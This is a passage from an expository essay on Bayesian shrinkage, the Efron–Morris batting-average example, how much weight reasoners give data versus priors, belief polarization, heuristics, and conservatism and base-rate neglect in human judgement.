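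Van Zwet, Tian and Tibshirani then compared shrunken estimates with the ordinary ones across the database. *Bayesians moving from defense to offense* (Gelman, 2023) reports van Zwet's summary that shrinkage roughly halved the average squared error, about as much as doubling the size of every trial would. The shrunken estimates did better both among significant results and among all results.

Van Zwet and Gelman (2020), in *A proposal for informative default priors scaled by the standard error*, argue that researchers should shrink estimates toward zero by default. They think a flat prior amounts to assuming that the effect is probably large. They built one prior from 86 replications of psychology experiments and another from 178 late-stage drug trials. For a result that just reaches significance, the psychology prior divides the estimate by 1.7 and the drug-trial prior by only 1.15, so the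 same z-value supports quite different conclusions in the two fields. For researchers without such a collection, van Zwet (2018), in *A default prior for regression coefficients*, suggests a normal prior around zero with a standard deviation equal to the standard error, which halves every estimate. He advises against using this prior when better outside information is available.

In these methods, the width of the prior depends on the standard error, and so on the size of the study. A researcher who analyses 100 people and then updates on 300 more will therefore get a different answer from one who analyses all 400 together, which violates Bayes' rule. Van Zwet and Gelman accept some inconsistency to have a default prior. They worry more about the difficulty of finding a collection of past studies that publication bias hasn't distorted.

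Chen, Guan and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Bayes learning from selectively reported confidence intervals*, addressed that problem using 326,060 z-values from medical abstracts, where non-significant results are unusually rare. They fitted their prior only to z-values of at least 2.1 in size, assuming that above this point a result's size no longer affects its chance of appearing. They then applied the prior to a trial that had found a 30% lower rate of MRSA infection in patients who received a treatment to clear the bacteria. The trial's z-value of −2.22 shrank to between −1.49 and −1.39, which corresponds to an infection rate about 20% lower.

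The main objection to using a prior from past trials is that a new study may not belong with them. Van Zwet, Schwab and Senn (2020), in *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage*, expect some Bayesians and some of their opponents to reject the idea that a trial is interchangeable with tens of thousands of others. A commenter on Gelman's post objected that a researcher whose theory predicts an unusual effect, and who has measured it better than anyone before, would have to move the estimate toward rivals' results. Van Zwet answered that one can include the study's quality in the prior, but that readers may not be convinced the study is better and may reasonably treat it like any other. Both have a point, since the prior is right on average for someone who knows nothing else about the new trial, but the researcher claims to know more.

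### The Clemente problem

In a famous example from baseball, the extreme result belonged to a player who really was exceptional. Efron and Morris took 18 players who had each batted 45 times early in the 1970 season and tried to predict their batting averages, the share of attempts that produce a hit, for the rest of the season. They deliberately included Roberto Clemente, who was already known as an exceptional hitter. A flat-prior agent would predict that each player would keep his early average. Efron and Morris instead shrank every average toward the group's average of 0.265, giving each player's own record a weight of only 0.21. They estimated that weight from how much the 18 records varied.

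| Player | First 45 attempts | Shrunken prediction | Rest of season |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clemente | 0.400 | 0.290 | 0.346 |
| F. Robinson | 0.378 | 0.286 | 0.298 |
| Johnstone | 0.333 | 0.277 | 0.222 |
| E. Rodriguez | 0.222 | 0.254 | 0.226 |
| Munson | 0.178 | 0.244 | 0.316 |

Shrinkage cut the total squared error by a factor of 3.5 and gave better predictions than the raw averages for 15 of the 18 players. The eight players with the best starts all did worse afterwards, and nine of the other ten did better. Predicting the group average, 0.265, for every player would have worked nearly as well as shrinkage. The typical error was about 0.065 for the raw averages, 0.037 for the group average and 0.035 for the shrunken predictions, based on the figures in *Limiting the Shrinkage for the Exceptional by Objective Robust Bayesian Analysis* (Pericchi and Perez, 2026).

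Clemente was one of the three players for whom shrinkage did worse than the raw average. Efron named the problem after him, describing it as a truly unusual case that "is learning too much from the experience of others". The shrunken prediction was 0.056 too low because Clemente was an exceptional hitter. But he had also had a lucky start, so the raw average was 0.054 too high, and the flat prior hardly did better even for him.

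A normal prior shrinks extreme and moderate records by the same fraction, so widening it doesn't solve the problem. Pericchi and Perez explain that a wider prior also reduces the shrinkage for ordinary players. The heavy-tailed priors they prefer raise the prediction for Clemente to as much as 0.314. Efron and Morris instead limited how far any estimate could move from the player's own record. One version raised Clemente's prediction to 0.334 and lowered the total squared error by a further 10%.

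The same limit made the prediction for Thurman Munson worse. Munson started at 0.178 and went on to hit 0.316, so his prediction needed more shrinkage, but the limit reduced it and moved the prediction from 0.244 down to 0.233. Nothing in the two players' first 45 attempts showed that Clemente's record reflected mostly skill and Munson's mostly bad luck. Baseball fans could tell that Clemente was different because they had watched him in earlier seasons. What they knew was also prior information, and it suited Clemente better than the average of 17 other players did.

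Whether a lower total error is worth a bad error on the best case depends on what the estimates are for. In his *Rejoinder* (2010) to comments on the article, Efron asks readers to imagine that the same numbers are cure rates for 18 experimental drugs against a terrible disease. Lowering the best drug's estimate from 0.400 to 0.294 (which comes from a slightly different calculation) then seems much less attractive, even if it improves the predictions for the other 17.

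*Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026) simulates trials of a drug that works overall but does nothing for one subgroup of patients. For this truly exceptional subgroup, the ordinary estimate has a typical error of 0.20 on a logarithmic scale, and one family of shrunken estimates has errors of 0.22 to 0.28. Shrinkage makes the drug look better there than it is. In a real trial, though, nobody knows which subgroup is unaffected, and attention goes to whichever one has the worst result. For the subgroup with the worst estimate, the typical error is 0.40 without shrinkage and 0.23 to 0.27 with it. The ordinary estimates also identify the unaffected subgroup less often, in 51% of the simulated trials compared with 63% to 67% for the shrunken estimates.

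How well shrinkage works therefore depends heavily on how much the true effects differ. *Estimation in multi‐arm two‐stage trials with treatment selection and time‐to‐event endpoint* found that shrinkage worked very well when all the treatments in a trial were equally good, but was more biased than the ordinary estimate when some were much better than others. In *Valuing Winners*, Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026) compared several corrections for the winner's curse in simulated experiments and found that none was best in every case. When the differences between treatments were large, the uncorrected estimate of the winner was the least biased. The uncorrected estimates were also good enough for choosing which treatment to adopt. Shrinking equally precise estimates toward a common centre doesn't change their order, so a flat-prior agent and an informed agent would often choose the same treatment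 and disagree only about how well it will work.

### When less weight on the data wins

So far the comparison has been with an agent that gives the data full weight. The same reasoning applies to any two agents that share a prior and differ in how far they move from it. Let the centre of the prior be off by b and the sample's estimate be off by e, both measured from the truth. An agent with weight w on the data makes an error of

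w·e + (1−w)·b

Squaring this gives w²e² + (1−w)²b², plus a term that is positive when the prior and the sample err in the same direction and negative when they err in opposite directions. Chance errors in a sample have nothing to do with errors in the prior, so if the prior is as likely to be too high as too low, that term averages out to zero. Now take two agents with weights w₁ and w₂, where w₁ is the smaller. The agent with the smaller weight has the smaller average squared error when

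(w₂² − w₁²)e² > [(1−w₁)² − (1−w₂)²]b²

Both sides contain the factor w₂ − w₁. Dividing it out and taking the square root gives the crossover point:

|e| > |b|·√((2 − w₁ − w₂) / (w₁ + w₂))

The rule leaves out response noise, such as an imprecise slider setting. If only the agent with the smaller weight makes such errors, the crossover point moves further out.

The next table applies the rule to a prior that is off by 0.2 in either direction. It shows the typical error (the square root of the average squared error) for four agents: one that ignores the data, the overconfident agent with τ = 0.1, the informed agent with τ = 0.2, and the flat-prior agent.

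| Sample is off by | Weight 0 | Weight 0.14 | Weight 0.39 | Weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.41 | 1.00 |

A different agent does best in each row. The flat-prior agent is best when the sample happens to be accurate, and the best weight to put on the sample falls as its error grows. The informed agent does better than the flat-prior agent once the sample is off by 0.13, and the overconfident agent does better than the informed one once it is off by 0.33.

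When a sample is extreme enough, the agent that ignores the data has the smallest error, because its error doesn't grow as the sample gets further off. It does better than the informed agent once the sample is off by 0.41, which happens in about one sample in ten when s = 0.25. Over all samples, however, its average squared error is 0.04, compared with 0.024 for the informed agent.

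## Whether doing better on extreme samples means reasoning better

An agent that ignores the data does better than the informed agent once a sample is misleading enough, yet nobody would call ignoring the data good reasoning. The human lead on extreme samples raises the same difficulty. Koonchanok and colleagues took that lead as a sign that gut reactions can be an advantage, "even when departing from rationality". Their argument runs roughly like this:

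1. People respond less to extreme samples than the Bayesian agents do.
2. On those samples, this brought people closer to the truth.
3. Responding so little departs from Bayesian reasoning.
4. So departing from Bayesian reasoning can be an advantage.

The conclusion is modest and may well be true. But none of the three steps leading to it is as secure as it looks.

### Less weight on every sample

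Koonchanok and colleagues summarise each agent's response to ΔR with a straight line. The line has the same slope everywhere, so people's lower sensitivity reflects their response to ordinary samples as much as to extreme ones. People might have spotted samples that looked wrong and dismissed them, which is how the researchers interpret the result. Or they might have given every sample a little less weight than Bayes' rule requires, which takes no judgement about the sample.

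Plotting estimates against sample slopes could show whether people give every sample the same reduced weight or dismiss the suspicious ones. Equal weighting produces a straight line, while dismissing suspicious samples produces a curve that rises and then falls back toward the prior. Participants also rated how reliable each sample seemed, so the ratings could show whether the people whose estimates moved least were the ones who distrusted their samples. The researchers put those ratings in their supplementary material and don't use them in the main comparison.

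The paper doesn't report how much weight people and the informed agent gave the data, but dividing their sensitivities by the flat-prior agent's gives rough estimates. Averaged over all sample sizes, the weight is about 0.46 for people and 0.60 for the informed agent. If the flat-prior agent's sensitivity was the same at every sample size, people's weight rose from about 0.30 with seven data points to 0.64 with thirty.

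### Judged against a truth that nobody could see

With those weights, the crossover rule implies that if the centre of the prior is off by b, people's weight gives a smaller average squared error than the flat-prior agent's once the sample is off by more than 0.61|b|. It beats the informed agent's weight once the sample is off by more than 0.95|b|. These crossover points don't depend on intuition, since a program that gave every sample a weight of 0.46 would overtake the two agents at the same points.

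The definition of ΔR determines the ranking at both ends of the scale. Copying the sample necessarily works when ΔR is 0, and whoever changes their estimates least has the advantage when ΔR is large. A participant who never moved the sliders after stating a prior would have had a sensitivity of zero, the best possible resilience score.

Analysts can sort their samples by distance from their own prior, but not by ΔR. When samples are sorted by that distance, the informed agent has the smallest average squared error at every distance, provided that its prior and its model of the data are right. In the name-length example, samples with a slope of 0.8 come from true slopes that average 0.31, which is the informed agent's estimate. About 9% of those true slopes are below 0.1 and about 11% are above 0.5. Someone who always answers 0.2 will do better than the informed agent when the true slope is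 low, worse when it is high, and worse overall.

Many samples in the experiment were misleading by chance, but the true answers rarely contradicted common sense because they also came from popular belief. A sample that contradicted common sense was therefore usually wrong, and resisting it usually led to a more accurate answer.

The crossover rule gives an idea of how much this matters. One unit of ΔR moves the flat-prior agent's slope by about 0.63, so if common belief is off by 0.1, people's weight should overtake the informed agent's at a ΔR of about 0.15. If common belief is off by 0.4, as it could easily be on a specialist subject, the crossover should be at a ΔR of about 0.6. Only 14% of the samples in the experiment had a ΔR of even 0.4.

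### Average answers and individual answers

The published comparison concerns people's average answer, but the same figures allow a rough estimate of how far off a single answer was. For each kind of agent, the estimate is √(A² + B²), where A is the mean divergence plus the sensitivity times ΔR, and B is the spread. The calculation keeps each agent's spread the same at every ΔR, as the researchers' statistical model does. The table shows these typical errors in points of divergence.

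| ΔR | People | Informed agent | Flat-prior agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.0 | 9.9 | 4.2 |
| 0.2 | 14.0 | 10.2 | 7.8 |
| 0.4 | 14.6 | 11.8 | 13.6 |
| 0.6 | 15.7 | 14.2 | 19.6 |
| 0.8 | 17.2 | 17.1 | 25.8 |

At a ΔR of 0.4, people's average answer was four times closer to the truth than the flat-prior agent's, but a single person's answer was typically a little further away. Individuals become more accurate than the flat-prior agent only slightly above 0.4, and they match the informed agent at about 0.8, which is very rare. The calculation leaves out lasting differences between participants, and including them would probably make people look worse.

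The direction of the sample's error matters too. People's average was already slightly too low, so upward error in the sample pulled it toward the truth before pushing it too high. By the same rough method, people's average error is 1.5 points at a ΔR of 0.2 and −4.2 points at a ΔR of −0.2, compared with 6.6 and −5.9 for the flat-prior agent. People's error is therefore about 5.1 points smaller than the agent's when the sample errs upward, but only 1.7 points smaller when it errs downward.

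People may have weighed the evidence well but recorded their answers badly, so the table can't show how well they reasoned. But the table is relevant to the advice to trust one's gut, because an analyst who follows that advice gets one noisy answer, not the average of 222 answers.

### Which Bayesian agent people departed from

People disagreed with one particular Bayesian agent, which took its prior from the slider settings and took the sample at face value. Other Bayesian agents would have disagreed with it too.

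The slider settings may not have matched what people believed. If the prior were a quarter narrower than the stated one, the informed agent's weight would fall from 0.60 to 0.46. So participants who set the confidence slider somewhat too low could have produced the observed sensitivity while following Bayes' rule exactly.

The informed agent also does not match the simulation. Because the slope varied from sample to sample, a sample could mislead even if its points lay perfectly on a line. The researchers describe the informed agent as combining the stated prior with the likelihood implied by the sample, which suggests an ordinary regression that ignores this variation. For the question about names, the slopes had a standard deviation of 0.236. Combining that with the standard error of 0.25 in the name-length example lowers the right weight on the data from 0.39 to 0.25. Even with an unlimited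 number of points in the sample, the right weight would be only 0.42.

The participants could have noticed this from the shifting imaginary samples they saw while setting the sliders. If they did, the lower weight they gave the data was closer to the ideal than the informed agent's weight.

### An agent that doubts the sample

Both of these corrections reduce the weight on every sample equally, but doubt about whether a sample is reliable grows as the sample becomes stranger.

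Suppose the informed agent from the name-length example, with a prior centred on 0, τ = 0.2 and s = 0.25, thinks there is a 10% chance that the sample is worthless, perhaps because somebody mixed up the columns of a spreadsheet. The slope of a worthless sample has nothing to do with the true slope and could be almost anything, so the agent expects it to follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The agent expects the slope of a sound sample to follow a much narrower normal distribution, with standard deviation 0.32.

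When the agent sees a slope x, it works out how likely the sample is to be sound:

P(sound | x) = 0.9·f(x) / (0.9·f(x) + 0.1·g(x))

Here f is the narrow bell curve for sound samples and g is the wide one for worthless samples. If the sample is sound, the best estimate is 0.39x, as before. If it is worthless, the agent has learned nothing and its estimate stays at 0. Averaging the two possibilities gives

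estimate = P(sound | x) · 0.39x

| Observed slope | Estimate without doubt | Chance that the sample is worthless | Estimate with doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.16 | 7% | 0.15 |
| 0.8 | 0.31 | 37% | 0.20 |
| 1.2 | 0.47 | 95% | 0.02 |

A slope of 0.4 is unremarkable, so doubt makes almost no difference to the estimate. A slope of 0.8 is suspicious, so the estimate rises by only 0.05 even though the observed slope has doubled. At 1.2, the agent is nearly certain that something went wrong, and its estimate returns almost to its prior. Even an agent that thought only one sample in a hundred was worthless would cut its estimate at 1.2 from 0.47 to 0.17.

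This agent is swayed much less by extreme samples than the informed agent is, and it follows Bayes' rule throughout. So a person who dismisses a bizarre chart may be reasoning rationally from a more realistic model of where charts come from.

It is less clear whether that excuses the participants. A computer drew all their samples from the true model, so none was worthless in this sense, and the instructions mentioned only noise. Doubt of this kind would have been a habit from ordinary life, where people do mix up columns and make up data. The habit can also cause errors, because if the true slope were 1.2, the agent in the table would dismiss most of the samples that showed it.

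### Doubt weakens evidence without reversing it

Philosophers of science have studied this kind of doubt about instruments. In *Bayesian networks and the problem of unreliable instruments*, Bovens and Hartmann (2002) assume that an instrument is either fully reliable or no better than a randomiser, which gives a positive report with some fixed probability whatever the facts. The scientist doesn't know which it is.

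In their numerical example, the scientist gives a hypothesis a probability of 1/2. A positive test result has a probability of 3/4 if the hypothesis is true and 1/4 if it is false. A positive report from a perfect instrument would raise the hypothesis's probability to 3/4. If the instrument has an even chance of being a randomiser that reports positive half the time, the same report raises it only to 5/8. With other numbers the rise may be tiny, but a positive report always raises the probability as long as the instrument has some chance of being reliable.

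A further report can undo part of the support that an earlier one gave a hypothesis. Suppose two different test results each have a 30% probability if the hypothesis is true and 5% if it is false, and one instrument reports both. With the other numbers from the example unchanged, the first report raises the probability of the hypothesis from 50% to 59%. The second lowers it to 57%, still above the initial 50%, because an instrument that keeps reporting improbable results is probably a randomiser. A second report of the same result always raises the probability further, whether it comes from the same instrument or an independent one.

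Claveau, in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, objects to treating unreliable sources as randomisers, because a source can also be unreliable by leaning toward a particular answer. Bovens and Hartmann's result depends on unreliable reports carrying no information. But if a source is more likely to report a relationship when none exists than when one does, its report is evidence against the relationship.

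Gershman (2018), in *How to never be wrong*, describes the same division of blame between a central belief and an auxiliary hypothesis, an assumption that connects the belief to the data. For the doctor with seven patients, the central belief h might be that two symptoms are unrelated, and the auxiliary a that the records are sound. Suppose the data d rule out the combination of the two but fit every other combination perfectly. Gershman takes the result from the philosopher Michael Strevens:

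P(h | d) = P(h) · (1 − P(a | h)) / (1 − P(a | h) · P(h))

If the doctor is 90% sure of h and, independently, 50% sure of the records, confidence in h falls to 82% and confidence in the records to 9%. If the doctor had been 90% sure of both, each would fall to 47%. Confidence in h always falls at least a little. The formula exaggerates the drops, because seven patients can't strictly rule anything out, but it explains why firm beliefs lose so little when a less certain assumption could be wrong instead.

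Gershman cites some evidence that people reason along these lines. In one experiment, participants chose between two mines that yielded gold or rocks. Some knew that a tycoon sometimes secretly replaced the contents with gold, and others knew that a bandit sometimes replaced them with rocks. Participants learned more from rocks in the tycoon's mines, where rocks had to be genuine, than in the bandit's. Research on stereotypes has found a pattern like the rise and fall in the table above. People revise a stereotype more after meeting someone who moderately contradicts it than after meeting someone who contradicts it completely, whom they treat as an exception.

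But explaining data away can be right or wrong. When the orbit of Uranus didn't fit Newton's theory of gravity, the astronomer Le Verrier blamed an unseen planet, and observers found Neptune. When Mercury's orbit didn't fit either, he blamed another unseen planet, Vulcan, but it doesn't exist, and the theory itself needed replacing. Anyone who judged his method by Neptune alone would think too highly of it. Likewise, anyone who judged people's scepticism only by samples already known to be misleading would think too highly of that scepticism.

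### When a belief should grow stronger

None of this explains the person who sees ice cream sales and shark attacks rise together and becomes more convinced that they are unrelated. The doubting agent can't respond this way because its estimate is an average of the prior and the ordinary Bayesian answer, so doubt can move the estimate back to the prior but not past it.

Data strengthen a belief only if they are more probable when the belief is true than when it is false. Someone might think the shark chart meets this condition if they believed that such charts circulate mostly as jokes about meaningless correlations. They would then take seeing the chart as a sign that the correlation is meaningless. Their belief about such charts is an assumption about why the chart exists, in addition to the suspicion that it may be wrong.

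Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, worked out when such assumptions can lead two Bayesians to update in opposite directions. The two agree on what affects what, and how strongly, but have different priors. They must move in the same direction if their priors affect what data they expect only through the hypothesis, but they can move in opposite directions if some other factor also affects the data.

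Their main example is a 1979 experiment by Lord, Ross and Lepper, in which supporters and opponents of the death penalty read about two invented studies, one finding that the penalty deters crime and the other that it doesn't. Both groups reported that their original views had become stronger. Jern and colleagues imagine a supporter, Alice, who is 80% sure that the penalty works and equally sure that most experts disagree with her. She thinks that studies reach the right answer 90% of the time if the experts are right, but only 50% of the time if the experts are wrong, because of bias.

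Conflicting studies are then a sign that the experts are wrong, and so, to Alice, that she is probably right. With these numbers, the two studies together raise her confidence from 80% to 88%, but the opposing study alone would lower it to 67%. She becomes surer only because the studies conflict, and a participant looking at a single scatterplot sees no such conflict.

Jern and colleagues claim only that the results can't rule out that the participants in 1979 thought like Alice. They also tested how unusual their examples were by choosing the probabilities at random. Depending on the network and the method, between 5% and 12% of the random settings made two Bayesians diverge.

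A standard Bayesian's current opinion must also match the opinion they expect to hold later, as Dorst points out in *Rational Polarization*. If a striking upward trend would make someone surer that there is no relationship, some other possible sample must make them less sure. A person who would become surer after an upward trend, a downward trend and no trend at all can't be a standard Bayesian, whatever they assume about jokes or biased researchers. Dorst thinks predictable shifts in opinion can still be rational when evidence is ambiguous, meaning the rational response to it isn't obvious, but this requires a different model of a Bayesian.

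### Whether people really move the wrong way

Mandelbaum (2018), in *Troubles with Bayesianism*, argues that people strengthen beliefs in ways that no Bayesian could. The key evidence is a 1975 study by Batson in which participants read a fake article claiming that newly found letters proved the New Testament a fraud. Among participants who believed Jesus was the son of God, those who rejected the article didn't change their belief, while those who accepted it as true came to believe more strongly.

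These readers had accepted the source, so doubt about it can't explain this. Mandelbaum attributes it to a "psychological immune system" that protects the beliefs people identify with. Evidence that threatens such a belief causes discomfort, which people relieve by believing more firmly.

Jern and colleagues offered a Bayesian account of the same study. In their account, a reader with a Christian worldview may expect true believers to face frequent challenges to their faith, so another challenge fits the belief. With their numbers, the believer goes from 82% to 87% and a sceptic from 18% to 14%. The mathematics works, but a reader who accepts that the letters are genuine has learned much more than that Christians face challenges. Mandelbaum is also sceptical about the model of the death-penalty study, because people usually overestimate how many others agree with them, and Alice assumes the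 opposite.

Haydar (2025), in *A New Foundation for Belief Updating?*, defends the Bayesian side, partly by arguing that most evidence contradicts the opposing view. People often moderate their political views after deliberation, and their answers become less partisan when they can earn small sums for correct ones. Haydar also suggests that the mind approximates Bayes' rule by drawing on a limited sample of remembered evidence. Evidence that helped form a belief comes to mind more easily, so someone might sincerely accept an article and still not draw on it when asked about their faith.

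This second suggestion is hard to test because, as Haydar admits, researchers don't yet understand how the mind selects its evidence, so it could be made to fit almost any result. The replication record, which Haydar puts in two footnotes, is more damaging to Mandelbaum. Only twelve believers in Batson's study accepted the article, all from a youth programme for high-school girls. Wood and Porter later looked for similar effects on 52 issues with more than 10,100 participants and found none. In repeats of the death-penalty study, people became more extreme only when researchers asked them afterwards how their views had changed, not when researchers measured their views before and after.

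So people probably rarely, if ever, do what the shark example describes. Koonchanok and colleagues measured beliefs before and after each sample, so their data could show how often participants' beliefs moved away from the sample they saw. But they analyzed how far beliefs were from the truth, which doesn't show this.

### The case for ignoring information

The best defence of the participants holds even if they weren't reasoning as Bayesians. Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009) argue in *Homo Heuristicus* that heuristics, simple rules that ignore some of the available information, can be more accurate than methods that use all of it. Koonchanok and colleagues cite this work to support their own view.

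The argument depends on the trade-off between variance, the error from reacting to noise, and bias, the error from not reacting enough to the truth. A rule that ignores information has more bias but less variance, and when samples are small, the reduction in variance can outweigh the added bias. *Homo heuristicus and the Bias–Variance Dilemma* (Brighton and Gigerenzer, 2012) therefore rejects the usual view that heuristics are second-best methods that save effort but are less accurate.

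This is a good argument against the flat-prior agent. It is weaker against the informed agent, which already accepts some bias to reduce variance and strikes the best balance if its assumptions are right. Yet departing from that balance adds little error. Suppose someone reduced the weight in the name-length example from 0.39 to 0.30, about the same proportion by which people's weight fell short of the informed agent's. If the prior is right, their average squared error would rise by about 4%. They would also have some protection against samples that are worse than the model allows for. That seems a reasonable choice for anyone who isn't sure of the model, though a Bayesian could get the same protection by putting the uncertainty into the model.

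In *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, Parpart, Jones and Love (2018) proved that two well-known heuristics are each what Bayesian inference becomes as its prior grows infinitely strong. Both are ways to choose between two options, such as a house in the city and one in the country. Tallying counts how many considerations favour each house and picks the one with more. Take-the-best looks only at the most predictive consideration on which the houses differ. When the prior has no strength, the same Bayesian inference becomes ordinary regression, the method used to find a best-fitting line.

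Parpart and colleagues found that Bayesian models between these extremes predicted best in all their simulations. They conclude that heuristics work because their built-in priors resemble the real environment, and that simplicity itself is no advantage. Giving information less weight is better than ignoring it. *Robust priors for regularized regression* shows how to put this into practice with a method that first fits a heuristic to the data, then shrinks the regression toward the heuristic's answer by an adjustable amount.

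Parpart and colleagues set aside limits on memory and computing time, but people have to work within those limits. For a person, a simple rule may be the only practical way to get near the Bayesian answer. *The ABC of heuristics* (2026) gives an example in which people watched components switch on and off and judged which ones affected which others. A model that approximated Bayesian inference using only simple counts of events matched their judgements at least as well as full Bayesian models did.

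A strong built-in prior, however, helps only when it fits the environment. *Cognitive success*, a paper on how to justify rules of reasoning, notes that no method of learning from experience is best in every environment, which is why Gigerenzer and others study which rules suit which environments. People's reluctance to believe surprising charts suited an experiment in which common belief was close to the truth and most surprising charts were due to chance. It would be much less useful to a scientist investigating a real but unexpected effect.

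## How people combine what they believe with what they see

Koonchanok and colleagues' participants moved less toward extreme samples than the informed agent did, a tendency psychologists call conservatism. One of the best-known findings about human judgement is base-rate neglect, in which people ignore what they already knew and rely too heavily on new evidence. The same person can have both tendencies, though they seem opposed, because conservatism concerns how people use the data and base-rate neglect concerns how they use the prior.

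### A formula with two exponents

The economist David Grether introduced a formula in 1980 that keeps the two apart. It works with odds, so a 20% chance becomes odds of 1 to 4. For two rival hypotheses, Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under the other. Grether's form gives each an exponent:

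posterior odds = (likelihood ratio)^c × (prior odds)^d

Bayes' rule is the case where c and d are both 1. Conservatism means that c is below 1, and base-rate neglect means that d is below 1.

Suppose a doctor thinks there is a 20% chance that two symptoms are linked, then sees a sample that is three times as probable with a link as without one.

| Agent | c | d | Posterior odds | Chance of a link |
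|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 43% |
| Base-rate neglect | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 60% |
| Flat-prior agent | 1 | 0 | 3 | 75% |
| Conservatism | 0.5 | 1 | 0.43 | 30% |
| Both biases | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.87 | 46% |

The agent with both biases gets close to the right answer because its errors happen to offset each other. They wouldn't if the prior and the data agreed. With prior odds of 4 to 1 in favour of a link, Bayes' rule gives 92% and this agent gives 78%.

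The formula also works for slopes, since it applies to any pair of possible values. When the prior and the likelihood are normal, the exponents have the same effect as changing s² to s²/c and τ² to τ²/d, so the weight on the data becomes

w = cτ² / (cτ² + ds²)

Only the ratio of c to d affects the estimate. In the name-length example, Bayes' rule gave the sample slope of 0.8 a weight of 0.39, for an estimate of 0.31. Halving d raises the estimate to 0.45, and halving c lowers it to 0.19. Halving both leaves it at 0.31 but makes the agent less sure, with a standard deviation of 0.22 instead of 0.16. Base-rate neglect therefore makes an agent more easily misled by spurious samples, and conservatism makes it less so.

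In Koonchanok and colleagues' experiment, people gave the data a weight of roughly 0.46, and the informed agent gave it roughly 0.60. This implies that people's c (their use of the data) was about 0.57 times their d (their use of the prior). They could have used their priors fully and the data too little (c = 0.57, d = 1), or used both too little, especially the data (c = 0.4, d = 0.7). People may therefore have neglected base rates even though their sensitivity to the data was low.

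### What people do with urns and poker chips

Most of the evidence on c and d comes from experiments with two urns whose contents are known. In a typical problem, one urn has 70% red chips and the other 70% blue. Someone picks an urn at random and draws eight red chips and four blue. Most people put the chance that the chips came from the mostly red urn at 70% to 80%, but the correct answer is 97%. An answer of 75% corresponds to a c of about 0.32.

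*Errors in Probabilistic Reasoning and Judgment Biases* (Benjamin, 2018) combines results from many such experiments. The last column of the table shows c divided by d.

| Experiments | c | d | c/d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole sample shown at once | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| Whole sample at once, with payment for accuracy | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.88 |
| One piece of evidence at a time | 0.53 | 0.88 | 0.60 |

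All the estimates are below 1, so people underuse both the data and the prior. The last ratio is close to the 0.57 from the scatterplot experiment, but this may be a coincidence because c varies a lot between problems. After a single draw, c averaged 0.70, and it was lower for larger samples.

Kahneman and Tversky showed how little attention people can pay to sample size. In their problem, two thirds of the cards in one deck had one mark, and two thirds of the cards in the other deck had a different mark. People saw a sample of 6, 12 or 60 cards, two thirds of them with the same mark, and estimated the probability that it came from the deck where that mark was more common. The correct probabilities were 80%, 94% and 99.9999%, but the median answers were 68%, 70% and 70%.

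Other experiments found a weaker version of this. The strength of evidence is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, so the strengths of independent pieces of evidence add up. Doubling a sample while keeping its proportions the same should therefore double its strength, but Benjamin's estimates imply that people treat the larger sample as only 1.3 times as strong. If the sample stays the same size but becomes twice as lopsided, they treat it as 1.8 times as strong, much closer to the correct factor of 2. Together, these responses can mislead people judging spurious samples, which tend to be small and striking. People may distrust a small sample somewhat, as they did in the scatterplot experiment, and still give it too much credit compared with a larger, less striking one.

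When researchers drew single numbers from one of two bell curves, people underreacted to values far from the centre of both curves. For other values, they were close to Bayes' rule or overreacted. An experiment by Beach with lettered cards suggests one reason. For some participants, one letter appeared on 3% of the cards in one deck and 6% in the other. For others, it appeared on 16% and 32%. The letter was equally good evidence in both cases, since it was twice as common in one deck as in the other, but people learned less from it when it was rare. They seem to discount evidence that is improbable under every hypothesis. That is a mistake if the decks are as described, though it could be a sensible habit when samples may be unreliable.

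Conservatism may also come from misjudging how probable different samples are. Peterson, DuCharme and Edwards asked 24 students to estimate the probability of drawing various samples from each urn. For samples of five and eight, the students spread the probabilities too evenly, which made surprising samples seem more normal than they are. When the researchers applied Bayes' rule to the students' own estimates, the results closely matched the students' conclusions. So the students may have followed the rule but applied it to inaccurate probabilities. This can't easily explain why people also underweight a single draw, since they presumably know that a chip from an urn with 70% red chips has a 70% chance of being red.

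The average value of c also doesn't show how much people differ. In several experiments, between a third and a half of participants didn't change their answer at all after a new piece of evidence. A group in which some people ignore a scatterplot and the rest follow it closely could have the same average weight on the data as one in which everyone compromises between the scatterplot and their prior belief.

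### When people neglect their priors

In *Base rate neglect and conservatism in probabilistic reasoning*, Howe, Perfors and colleagues (2022) measured both biases in the same people. In the main part of their first experiment, 107 people drew a bar chart of their beliefs about the share of red chips in a bag, saw four red chips and one blue chip, and then drew the chart again. About half gave their own stated prior almost no weight, and about half were conservative. The correlation between the two measures was only 0.04, so knowing that someone neglected their prior was almost no help in predicting how they used the data.

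These participants had little reason to defend their priors, because nobody had told them anything about the bag. In a later experiment, 26% of participants who received a prior as a chart ignored it, compared with 44% of those who had to come up with their own. Someone with a firm belief about social media and sleep might give that belief even more weight.

Howe and colleagues also defined neglect differently from Grether. They modelled each person's working prior as a mixture of the stated prior and a flat one. Grether's d widens the whole prior, whereas a mixture keeps its peak and adds a flat layer that extends far to both sides. If the informed agent in the name-length example mixes its prior half and half with a flat prior from −2 to 2, its weight on the data is 0.51 for a sample slope of 0.2 and 0.89 for a slope of 0.8. An agent with d = 0.5 has a weight of 0.56 in both cases. So someone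 who neglects a prior by mixing it with a flat one almost abandons it when the sample is extreme, which is when the prior would have helped most if the sample is spurious.

Base-rate neglect also makes earlier evidence count less than later evidence. When evidence arrives piece by piece, each posterior becomes the prior for the next piece, so an agent that underweights its prior also underweights everything it learned earlier. In *The effects of base rate neglect on sequential belief updating*, Ashinoff, Buck and colleagues worked out this effect for people who watch eight beads come out of a hidden box. With a prior weight of d = 0.88, the value in their simulations, the first bead ends up with only 41% of the last bead's influence (0.88⁷ ≈ 0.41).

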